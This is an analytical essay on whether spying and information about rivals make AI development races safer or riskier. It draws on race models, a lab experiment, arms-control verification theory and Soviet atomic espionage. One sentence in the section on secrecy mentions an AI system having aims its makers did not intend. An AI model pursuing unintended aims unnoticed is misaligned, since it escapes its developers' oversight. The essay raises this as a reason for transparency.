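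For example, suppose a cut to safety lowers a project's chance of building a safe system from 80 to 79.6 per cent, a proportional drop of 0.5 per cent, and raises its chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent, a proportional rise of 2 per cent. The ratio of the drop to the rise is 0.25. If the rival is equally careful, the cut benefits the project only if it values a safe victory by the rival at less than about 75 per cent of its own. If the cut raised the chance of winning by only a fifth of a percentage point, the ratio would be above 1, and no project that puts any value on a rival's safe victory would make it.

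In this version, a spy's reports on how careful the rival is matter as well as those on its progress. If the rival is so much more careful that the project would value the rival's victory above its own, the project should move resources back into safety. News that a rival is reckless strengthens the case for cutting safety, but a cut may still not be worthwhile. A commenter corrected the post's example of a reckless rival, and the author accepted the correction. In the corrected example, a project whose rival is reckless but has no worse aims should start cutting safety only if its own chance of winning is below a quarter. A project that wrongly believed it was that far behind would cut safety needlessly, so it would benefit from a good spy.

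Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had been puzzled by the claim that information makes a race more dangerous. In a comment under the post, he said he found the cliff a more satisfying explanation. If a team doesn't know its rival's capability, the finish line is blurred, because the team cannot tell whether a small cut in safety will put it in front. Anything else that blurs the line should have a similar effect. Shah thought the line was mostly blurred already, since nobody can be sure who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. He concluded that it was probably not a problem for teams to have a little more information about each other, though he used such models mainly for qualitative lessons that matched his intuition.

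The second half of Shah's argument depends on how much coming second matters. It is tolerable in a software market, but would matter far more in the race that Shulman and Armstrong feared, where a few months' lead might be decisive. Another commenter doubted that the pressure came from a final race. On this view, developers compete in hundreds of rounds, and in each, money and influence go to whoever has the slightly stronger system. If so, a company may cut corners on next quarter's product however far behind its rivals are, and reassuring it about the final race will change little.

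### When luck can beat a lead

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, turned the objection about the cliff into a full model. This was the published version of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They kept the capabilities, safety levels and enmity of the 2013 model, limited it to two states, and replaced the certain victory of the higher score with a probability. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

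exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. When *m* is 0, a coin toss decides the winner, and as *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model. A state with a score 0.1 better than its rival's wins about 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 2, 65 per cent if it is 6, and 88 per cent if it is 20.

As in the draft, states relax when they find they are far apart and race harder when they find they are close. Decisiveness (*m*) determines which effect is stronger. For a race with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated that public knowledge is more dangerous only when *m* is above 6. Below that, states are safer if they know each other's progress, except at very low values, where they take every precaution whatever they know.

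When two rivals are exactly level, a state that gives up a small amount of safety ε raises its chance of winning by *m*ε/4. Balancing this against the added risk, as in the 2013 model, gives a safety level of 2/(*em*), where *e* is enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, rivals who know they are level take every precaution if *m* is 2, but their safety drops to 0.37 if *m* is 6 and 0.11 if it is 20. In the 2013 model it would be zero. Learning that a rival is level is therefore much less harmful when *m* is small, meaning that luck plays a large part.

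As a race becomes less decisive, states that cannot see each other's capabilities are slower to cut back on risk. A weak state still gambles because it fears it is behind, whereas under public knowledge both sides can see that a gamble is hardly worth making. Emery-Xu and colleagues also proved that a race in which states know nothing is always at least as safe as one in which they know only their own capability, which means that part of the 2013 result still holds.

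Their example is better evidence that the information hazard can vanish than that it is large when it appears. With *m* infinite, the 2013 formulas give almost exactly the same risk, about 49.5 per cent, whether or not the two states can see each other. Whatever gap opens when *m* passes 6 must close again as luck disappears altogether. (The article also gives a condition for public knowledge to be worse in a perfectly decisive race, but the cube in it seems to be a misprint. The 2013 formulas give μ > ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²)/(3*e*), as long as μ is at least 1 + *e*.)

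Decisiveness probably increases during a race. Early on, nobody knows which approach will work, and a weaker project may stumble on the right one. Later, the route is clear and extra resources lead to progress more reliably. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore recommend openness about capabilities early in a technology's development and privacy near the end. In their 2022 draft, they argued that if developers can reach transformative AI by training known kinds of system with more data and computing power, small differences between them may be highly decisive, and it may be safer for them to obscure their performance. They considered openness safer if a new idea is still needed, because the race is then less predictable.

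This is a problem for anyone who hopes spying will calm a race. Reassurance should work best while the prize is distant, but governments then have little reason to spy. By the time they are spying hard, the race may have become so decisive that accurate news of a rival's progress does harm. The 2023 article cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. The advice for late races matters more to readers who expect it sooner.

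Emery-Xu and colleagues say the public scenario could arise because espionage had made secrets impossible to keep. But they treat what each side knows as given, and suggest that later research model how states choose whether to spy or disclose. They also assume that both sides agree on how decisive the race is. A state may cut corners on safety if it thinks its rival sees the race as decisive, even if it doesn't see it that way itself. A spy might therefore do some good by reporting what the rival's scientists believe about the technology.

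In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser can cause one, for instance by testing a half-finished system. This makes the race riskier whatever the states know about each other's progress, because each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. A leader that learns it is safely ahead should also be less reassured, since its own care no longer protects it from its rival's accident. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

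### Evidence from past races

The same article sorts four historical cases by whether rivals could see each other and how large the gap was. The missile race of the 1950s is the example of hidden capabilities and a large gap, a combination the model predicts will be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. This is doubtful, because Kennedy continued the build-up after satellites had shown how few there were. The article's example of the opposite case, a visible rival close behind, is the launch of Sputnik, after which the United States sped up its own satellite programme and launched a satellite within four months.

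The other two cases fit less well. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without provoking a race. The article treats this as a case where the gap was small and secrecy prevented a race, but it is unclear which capable leader South Africa was close behind. The article also cites states that stay within the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence that states known to be behind do not race, but many of them also had allies to protect them and penalties to fear. In most of these cases the risk was an arms build-up or foreign retaliation, whereas the models are about developers who skip precautions.

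The Manhattan Project is closer to what the models describe. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the British and American governments were much surer that a bomb would work. Secrecy tightened and spending rose, reaching 0.4 per cent of American GDP by 1944. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race becoming more decisive.

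The Manhattan Project also provides the best anecdote for the view that knowing a rival is behind can reassure developers. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take up atomic research, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Better spying on Germany in 1939 could have given him at least some of that knowledge. But Emery-Xu and colleagues add in a footnote, citing Daniel Ellsberg, that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. By then it had a large staff, a budget and other reasons to finish.

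### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people react to a competitor in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis uses 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both companies chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

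Whoever had gone further at the end won a prize worth £2, and players who were level shared it. A winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had played unsafely in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

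Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. They had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but both groups chose the unsafe option about 56 per cent of the time. People's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which the researchers added later, played unsafely 64 per cent of the time.

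They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. If the competitor had just played unsafely, the odds that a participant would do so were 1.8 to 2.4 times higher, depending on the analysis. A participant otherwise equally likely to play safely or unsafely would then have about a 65 to 70 per cent chance of playing unsafely.

The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. In the fullest analysis, after a round in which both players had been safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). It was not significant when the researchers left out each person's first choice, and the simpler analyses estimated an effect in the opposite direction. After a round in which the participant had played unsafely and the competitor safely, being ahead was associated with slightly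 more unsafe play. People who like the unsafe option tend to get ahead by using it, which could hide a real fear of falling behind, but the data do not separate these two influences.

Even the evidence for imitation is open to doubt, because the effect of the competitor's last move narrowly missed significance in a different kind of regression that the researchers had planned in advance. Fernández Domingos and Han say that their main findings are exploratory and that the associations may not be causal. The stakes were also small, nobody's setback hurt anyone else, and 44 per cent of the participants analysed came from South Africa.

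For the argument about spying, the experiment's main limitation is that every participant saw the competitor's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position after each round. It shows how people behave when they can see a rival but does not compare them with people who cannot. To test whether seeing a rival's progress reassures people, researchers would have to show it to some pairs and hide it from others. Ideally, they would also include a third group that was misled first, as Khrushchev misled the Americans.

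If the findings hold up, evidence of a rival's conduct would be more useful than evidence of its progress, as the inequality in the forum post also implies. A report that a rival is behind might calm the leader a little, but a report that the rival is taking precautions might calm both sides, because people seem to copy what they see. For the same reason, a report that a rival is being reckless would make the other side more reckless too.

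### Leaked plans in a repeated game

Copying a rival's last move only makes sense if there will be another move. Economists have long known that players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation that would collapse in a single meeting, because each can punish the other later. But such games also have bad equilibria, in which both sides cheat forever because each expects the other to. In *Information leakage forces cooperation*, Matsui (1989) studied a two-person repeated game with a small probability of espionage.

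In Matsui's set-up, each player plans for the whole game, including how to respond to anything the other might do. There is a small chance that a player will discover the other's plan before the game begins and can then revise their own. Matsui shows that this possibility eliminates the bad equilibria, leaving only outcomes that neither player could improve on without making the other worse off.

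Suppose North and South both plan to skip their safety tests in every round. North could add a clause to its plan saying that if South opens with a particular odd sequence of moves, North will start testing and continue for as long as South does. The clause does North almost no harm if South never learns of it, because South would hardly ever play that sequence by accident. If a spy does bring South the plan, South can play the sequence and both sides end up testing, which leaves North better off. South can reason in the same way, so it is no longer stable for both to skip their tests forever.

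This is the theory's most favourable result for espionage, but it concerns knowledge of a rival's plans, not its capabilities. Matsui's spy learns what the other player intends to do in every future situation. A report on the size of a computing centre doesn't reveal those intentions, and a government may not have decided what it will do. The result also requires the player whose plan has leaked to keep following it, which is a lot to expect of a government that changes its ministers or discovers the leak.

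The assumption that the game repeats is harder to satisfy. In a made-up example, each side gets 3 points a round if both test and 1 if both skip. A side that skips while the other tests gets 5, and after that neither ever tests again. Cheating then gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 in every later one, so it brings no net gain on average as long as each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. In a race to an intelligence explosion, there may be no later round in which to punish a successful cheat, and a disaster would also end the game.

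Before that point, an AI race looks somewhat like a repeated game. Companies release one system after another, see some of what their rivals do, and have time to respond. They may not need precise information about each other to cooperate. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a laboratory study of the prisoner's dilemma, people kept cooperating whether they saw each other's past moves exactly or received only noisy signals, public or private. They adjusted their strategies to the quality of the information.

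But this kind of cooperation depends on the players not knowing which round will be last. If a spy reports that a rival is one training run from the finish, her government loses that uncertainty and has less reason to keep its side of an unwritten bargain, even if the rival has kept to it so far.

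## Can a rival be watched without being copied?

A government may want to know only how far a rival has got and whether it is keeping its promises. But most ways of finding out also reveal something about the rival's methods or weak points, and the rival knows this. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this problem explains much of the world's military spending. Two rivals who arm at the same pace end up poorer and in about the same position relative to each other, so both would gain from a deal to stop. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for the lack of deals, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let foreign inspectors look wherever they liked. States rarely do so, because an inspector who can find a hidden missile can also learn how to attack the base.

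### Too little access and too much

In their model, one state may try to build a new weapon in secret while another watches. An attempt succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and then everyone knows about the weapon. If it has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability τ. An attempt costs *k*, and *G* is how much better off success leaves the cheat than punishment would. A deal saves the two sides *S* between them, which is the most the cheat can lose if the deal ends. Leaving out the model's discount for future periods, a deal deters cheating if

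(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the chance that the cheating is detected, multiplied by what the cheat then loses. The right side is the expected gain from trying. With invented values of λ = 0.2, *S* = 10, *k* = 1 and *G* = 40, the watcher needs at least a 62.5 per cent chance of detecting the attempt. If success is worth 30 instead of 40, the watcher needs at least 37.5 per cent. This minimum chance of detection is the transparency requirement, and it rises with the expected gain from cheating.

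The host also has a limit. Closer monitoring teaches the watcher things that would help it in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would do better to use them than to keep the deal. A deal that depends on inspections is therefore possible only if

transparency minimum ≤ level of monitoring ≤ security maximum.

Suppose North needs the 62.5 per cent chance of catching South in a forbidden training run. Its satellites and spies give it 40 per cent. Inspectors at the doors of South's computing centre would raise this to 55, and inspectors inside would raise it to 80. If the centre does only medical research, South might safely accept anything up to 90 per cent, so the two can agree on inspectors inside. If the building also runs South's military planning, South's limit might be 60, which is less than North needs, so no inspection scheme would satisfy both governments even if both wanted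 the deal.

If North's satellites and spies had reached 65 per cent on their own, the two sides would not have needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal. It exposes nothing new, because North would have collected the same information anyway. This is a clear argument for good spying, but it holds only if the spies find evidence of compliance and North then honours the deal.

In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing except whether each side was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a cheat would gain no more than it could have gained without a deal, and both sides would save money until one of them cheated. This is less reassuring for AI, because if North stops work under a deal and South suddenly resumes, North may be worse off than if it had kept racing. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both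 sides can arm, but they assume that neither can get far in the short time before the other can react. An intelligence explosion of the kind Shulman and Armstrong feared would violate that assumption.

### Battleships and palaces

Between the world wars, naval powers made closed deals in the Washington and London treaties, which limited large warships without providing for inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one fairly soon from one source or another. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but governments did not think such an excess mattered much. The limits held until the mid-1930s.

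The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so a deal needed inspectors. France insisted on them, but Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little the promise was worth. Governments saved money on battleships but could still arm in other ways, much as the SALT limits left the superpowers free to add warheads.

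Spying damaged inspections in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the weapons. The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters.

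American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was still hiding something. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. That is probably too confident, since Washington had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. But the spies did give Iraq a good reason to obstruct inspections even though it had no banned weapons left.

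The arms races in their three historical settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the trade-off may not have caused all of it. Governments can also change their minds about how dangerous inspections are. Before the INF Treaty, Soviet political leaders decided that their generals opposed inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's page on Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

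### When better sensors make a deal harder

Sensors that work from outside a country generally help. Satellites need no permission, and Vaynman expected in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that small, cheap ones would make agreements more likely. Nearly 1,000 satellites weighing ten kilograms or less were operating by April 2021, most of them owned by companies and universities. Governments can show commercial pictures to the public without exposing their own spy satellites, which makes it easier to accuse another country of cheating. An inspection also puts fewer of the host's secrets at risk if everyone has already seen the base. By the same logic, past spying can make a later inspection less risky for the host.

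Sensors inside a country raise a different problem, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. The host has to know what a device can collect and what it did collect. A human inspector makes this difficult, because the host can choose her route but cannot stop her from turning her head or check what she remembers. A fixed camera makes it easier, since both sides can agree on its view and resolution. A swarm of small drones may make it hardest, because the host would worry that they might stray, and the state that owned them would have to reveal how they worked to prove otherwise.

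Vaynman had similar doubts about AI as a monitoring tool. Software that sorts millions of images could find missiles or track troops, but a host would struggle to guess what else it might extract from harmless-looking data. The monitoring state would not want to reveal its algorithms, and even their designers might be unable to explain the results. AI could also help a state cheat. Researchers had shown that a few stickers could make software misread a street sign, and the same trick might let a state disguise a tank as a delivery van. She concluded that AI would probably make agreements less likely. The software has improved greatly since 2021, which makes violations easier to find but also makes a host's fears more reasonable.

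Spies can also weaken monitoring by stealing details of how the sensors work, which may harm an agreement more than stealing a weapon design. In 1979, American officials worried that the Soviet Union had acquired details of U.S. reconnaissance satellites and could use that information to hide weapons. Congressional leaders then asked whether the United States could still verify SALT II.

### Where AI falls among other technologies

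*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes technologies with both civilian and military uses by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need more access to detect a violation when the uses look alike, and they will see more unrelated secrets in the process if the technology is widely used.

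| | Narrow range of uses | Used throughout the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few barriers to a deal | Warships and aircraft: watching from outside, or limited access |
| Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections that states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no deals |

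Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". They examined 24 technologies and found that the pattern of agreements largely fitted their theory. The fit may look better than it is, because it is hard to judge how distinguishable a technology was without being influenced by knowing that its treaty failed. Still, the comparison shows why "dual use" alone is a poor reason to give up on an agreement. Nuclear reactors have civilian uses too, but inspectors can visit a reactor without seeing much of the host's army.

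Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical traces, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from civilian to military use. Most AI is hard to distinguish by the last measure because it can be converted quickly. An intelligence agency could look for holes in a rival's networks with the same model that a company used to write commercial software earlier that day.

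Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work. But they think a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be different. It would need the largest computing centres, which satellites can see, and it would not be part of the economy until it was finished. A state could further limit what monitoring exposes by keeping its military computers in other buildings. In Vaynman and Volpe's table, the project would move from the worst corner to the best.

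Katzke and Futerman also think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They treat the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap the last two payoffs.) If one state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* to it and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above 1/9. Even a mediocre intelligence service might provide that much confidence.

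The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone is worth 9, North should hold back only if *p* is above a half, and if it is worth more than 10, North should race even when it is certain that South will not. Katzke and Futerman defend a low number by arguing that a lone racer risks war, loss of control over its own system and the end of its political order. North's president would choose a higher number if she thought her engineers had solved these problems. If she were wrong, monitoring South would not correct her, because her mistake would be about her own project.

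Katzke and Futerman note in a footnote that the project may not stand out if developers learn to spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms reduce the computing power it needs, because the giant building that would reveal it may disappear. Even if the building stays, Daley wrote in August 2026, the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An analyst who sees it in satellite images learns that its owner could train a very large system, but not what the next run is for. Newer models can also gain abilities without a new training run when their owners give them more computing power to reason with.

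Daley is more persuasive about purpose, but Katzke and Futerman have the stronger argument about tracking. A rival that wants to track the leading project rather than enforce a ban may learn a good deal from chips and electricity.

Daley mainly warns that the separate problems make each other worse. A laboratory that reports its chip use every month may reveal how often it runs experiments, and reports of broken chips may reveal how reliable a country's computers are. The host also has to consider what a rival might later learn by running future software on the records it keeps today. If these risks lead the host to hand over less, the monitoring state has more doubts and asks for more access. Domestic opponents can use those doubts to demand stricter checks, as they did in the 1963 dispute over test inspections. Stricter checks then make the host more afraid of spying.

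As a partial remedy, Daley proposes "filterable" monitoring systems, which would separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the host check what they collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leakage this way in six limited tasks. Daley does not think anyone has shown that the approach would work across a whole treaty against a determined state, and he expects it only to slow the cycle he describes.

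### What the atomic spies took

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a 2021 report published under the initials GAA, uses archives and earlier histories to examine what Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project might teach people about AI. The spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees, but they gave Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material as well as news of how the work was going.

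The most valuable item the Soviet Union received was the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall were the two most important spies, and the design arrived twice, from separate sources. The second copy mattered because the Soviet project's leaders feared the Americans had planted false plans, and they had reason to think Stalin would have them shot if their first test failed.

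The stolen design also weakened a control on materials. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, which made it hard for the Soviet Union to produce enough enriched uranium for the simplest kind of bomb, in which one piece of uranium is fired into another. The Soviets' poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium, and the spies showed them how to turn plutonium into a working weapon. The spies also supplied engineering information, including plans for the American uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and tiny samples of uranium-235.

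Some of the help was public. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of its atomic bomb project. The report left out the most sensitive details but revealed the scale of the effort and hinted at which methods worked. Soviet managers used it as a checklist of problems and a textbook for new engineers. General Groves, who allowed its release, thought the technical secrets mattered most. His critics thought an outline of a successful programme would save a rival a great deal of time, and the historian Michael Gordin considers them more right than wrong. The episode suggests that publishing achievements while keeping techniques secret is difficult, since a good description of an achievement tells competitors where to look.

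### Time saved, or only doubt?

The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, reports estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. If so, espionage shortened the American monopoly from six or seven years to four. Holloway also stresses that the Soviet scientists were already very good, which is why they could use the information they received.

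Gordin is less sure that the Soviets saved any time. They checked the stolen data so laboriously that they might have done nearly as well without it, though he grants that it spared them a good deal of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, and accepts a saving of two or three years as plausible. The point about checking seems right for a design that worked, but nobody can rerun the Soviet programme without its spies, and Holloway's dates rest on judgement.

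Greater certainty may have contributed to the Korean War. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Stalin refused in 1948 to back a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the Americans would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he believed his new bomb would deter them. If the Soviet bomb had been delayed, the war might have started later or not at all.

This is possible but far from proven. By 1950 the Communists had won the Chinese civil war and American troops had left South Korea, and either change could have made Stalin bolder. According to the same report, he also thought less of the bomb's military value than the Americans did. Even so, the race models leave out the danger described in this argument. They cover how much care a team takes while building a weapon, but not how much it will risk once it has one, which was the choice Stalin faced.

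### Did the leak even things out?

Hall wanted to balance power between states. He was 19 and working on the bomb when he offered his help to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. According to a former KGB officer's notes from the agency's archives, Hall thought the Soviet Union should know about the bomb and follow its progress so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. In 1995, after the American government released the intercepted messages that exposed him, he suggested that he might have helped prevent a nuclear attack on China around 1949 or the early 1950s.

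Hall also said in later life that he had first meant only to tell the Soviet Union that the bomb project existed, which would have been capability information. The archive notes suggest that he wanted to pass on more from the start, and he soon gave away technical secrets. A spy who has access to both kinds of information, and whose handler asks for more, will probably pass on both.

His case can be used to test equalization, the idea that racing becomes pointless if the winner's methods reach everyone. The Americans did not know about the atomic leaks during the war, so the leaks could not have calmed them. A leader has less reason to race only if it expects its work to spread, and it will then usually try to tighten security. The Soviet test of 1949 revealed that the gap had closed, but a race for the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, followed. In January 1950 President Truman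 announced that the United States would continue work on it, and the Soviet Union was already working on one too.

Equalization may still have restrained the side that won the first race. The United States never used nuclear weapons again, even in Korea. But in 1950 the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs and no good way to deliver them to American cities, so its arsenal explains only part of American restraint in those years. A more stable balance came later, and the Soviet Union would probably have reached it without spies. Hall called the years before that balance very dangerous.

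The effect of a leak in an AI race would depend on what leaked. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that stolen ideas will matter less if progress comes mainly from training larger systems, since a thief would still need the chips. Engineering details might help more. The paper also predicts that spies would struggle to pass on tacit knowledge, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying. A thief who copies a finished model's weights needs only enough computing power to run the model, whereas Soviet engineers who had a bomb design still had to build reactors and make plutonium.

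Such a copy would equalize very quickly, and a careless buyer or government could get it as easily as a careful one. Unlike advocates of equalization, Ladish and Heim (2022), in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, therefore argue that protecting AI companies from theft could reduce competitive pressure and make it harder for reckless developers to build dangerous systems. A company that expects to keep its work to itself for a year has less need to rush than one that expects to lose it in a week. This is at least as plausible as the hope that leaks would make winning the race less attractive, and it fits the nuclear case better.

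### Should people worried about safety oppose spying?

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that AI espionage would probably increase the danger of a catastrophe. Starting from the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, it argues that spying shrinks the leader's margin, gives teams more knowledge of each other and increases enmity between them. It suggests that people who care about safety might therefore help to prevent spying, even if they have no preference about which project wins.

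The point about knowledge is weak, because in that model public knowledge of capabilities sometimes lowers the risk. The point about the leader's margin is stronger, though it applies to stolen techniques and hardly at all to progress reports. But even theft could make the race safer by narrowing the gap. The 2021 report cites a newer model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe in which a laggard far behind a hated rival may take risks with safety because it has no other chance of winning. The report accepts this but argues that the enmity added by the theft would outweigh the benefit.

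The argument therefore depends heavily on enmity. One commenter under the report doubted that spying adds much to enmity, since even allies are known to spy on each other. The reply was that governments have already allowed for the spying they expect, but still react strongly to an unsuspected spy in a sensitive post. The exposure of Soviet agents in 1946, which turned many Americans against sharing control of atomic energy, supports the reply. But enmity in the race model means how much a team loses when its rival wins, and a government can be furious about a spy without changing its view of how much it would lose.

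The report also gives reasons to be careful about secrecy, the usual remedy. Secrecy rules tend to spread and to outlast their purpose. When a laboratory is secretive, fewer outsiders can notice that an AI system has aims its makers did not intend, and safety warnings pass more slowly between projects. Strict background checks may drive away some of a conscientious laboratory's best researchers, whom a less scrupulous competitor can then hire. During the Cold War, the United States deported the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven suspicions of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

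A laboratory can keep its model's weights secret and still publish its safety findings and let outsiders test the system. This selective secrecy addresses much of the worry about theft, though security officials may find it simpler to classify everything.

### How does a leader know that it leads?

Another objection in the comments was that the report's aim of stopping spying conflicts with its aim of giving a clear leader time for safety work. A leader can take that time only if it knows it is ahead. If every project is secret and nobody spies, a cautious planner should assume that her rivals are at least level with her and cut her safety work to the minimum.

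The reply was that the world might know which AI projects exist and roughly what their systems can do, while their methods stay secret. Each team could then see the size of its lead without spying, which would only shrink the lead and make the teams angrier. In the first section's example, North would learn from public results that South was a year behind and restore its tests, without having its methods stolen.

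The objector then asked how anyone would arrange "honest and credible disclosure" of such things, and the discussion ended without an answer. Such disclosure is hard to trust because a laggard can exaggerate, as Khrushchev did with his missiles, and a leader can keep its best system out of public tests. Anyone who wants to replace spying with disclosure needs a way to make the disclosure hard to fake.

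Placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories is one possible way to watch a rival without copying it. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026). The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. In September he committed Anthropic to accept embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

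An evaluator who works inside a company could see systems before their release and confirm that a promised test or pause had taken place. She could report that a model still fails at month-long programming tasks, or that it now does most of the work of the company's engineers, without revealing how it was trained. The reply in the comments had assumed that capability could be separated from technique in this way. Coe and Vaynman recommend a similar arrangement for two states that cannot trust each other's inspectors, in which a third party sees everything and reports only on compliance.

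They warn that both sides have to trust such a monitor, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections shows how easily one side can destroy that trust. Beijing would have little reason to believe American evaluators invited by an American company, and might suspect them of hiding a secret project. The company might fear that one of them worked for a foreign service. The evaluators would also still know technical secrets when they changed jobs. Hiring staff from several countries, limiting what each person sees, and using a fixed format for reports could reduce these risks, but would make the inspection less thorough.

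In the September pledges, American companies made commitments about their own laboratories. To show a rival government how far those laboratories have got, the companies would also have to agree on what the evaluators may publish and let them publish bad news. Even an accurate report might lead a Chinese developer that is far behind to take more risks.

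## Would monitoring give enough warning, and what would the watcher do?

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can report only on what its owners let them see. If a government hides a project from them, its rivals have to find it some other way, and early enough to act. Warning of a breakout is useful when

time to detect + time to respond < time the rival needs to gain a decisive lead.

### One warning in time and one too late

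Suppose South decides to build a secret computing centre and train a decisive system there. Building takes 18 months, and training and testing take six, so the breakout takes 24 months. North's analysts spot the building site after ten months. Their government needs another six to choose and carry out a response, so it has acted by month 16, eight months before South would finish.

Now suppose South already has a large data centre that serves ordinary customers. It quietly reassigns most of its chips to AI systems that do AI research, and five months of this would put it decisively ahead. North hears about the change after three months, from an engineer who complains to a friend abroad. North needs four months to respond, so its response comes two months too late. To respond in time, it would have had to find out within the first month.

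Detection also depends on luck. If North has a 15 per cent chance each month of noticing a breakout, it has about a 95 per cent chance of noticing the secret building in time, because it has 18 months to do so. With the same spies and satellites, it has only a 15 per cent chance of catching the switch inside the existing centre in time.

How much warning a government needs depends on how it plans to respond. Negotiating a treaty can take years, and sanctions may take months to have an effect, but a cyberattack that North has prepared in advance might take days. North had 14 months left when it noticed the building site, which is long enough to talk, but two months when it heard about the existing centre. Late warning therefore favours violent responses, and a government that expects its warnings to come late has a reason to prepare an attack beforehand.

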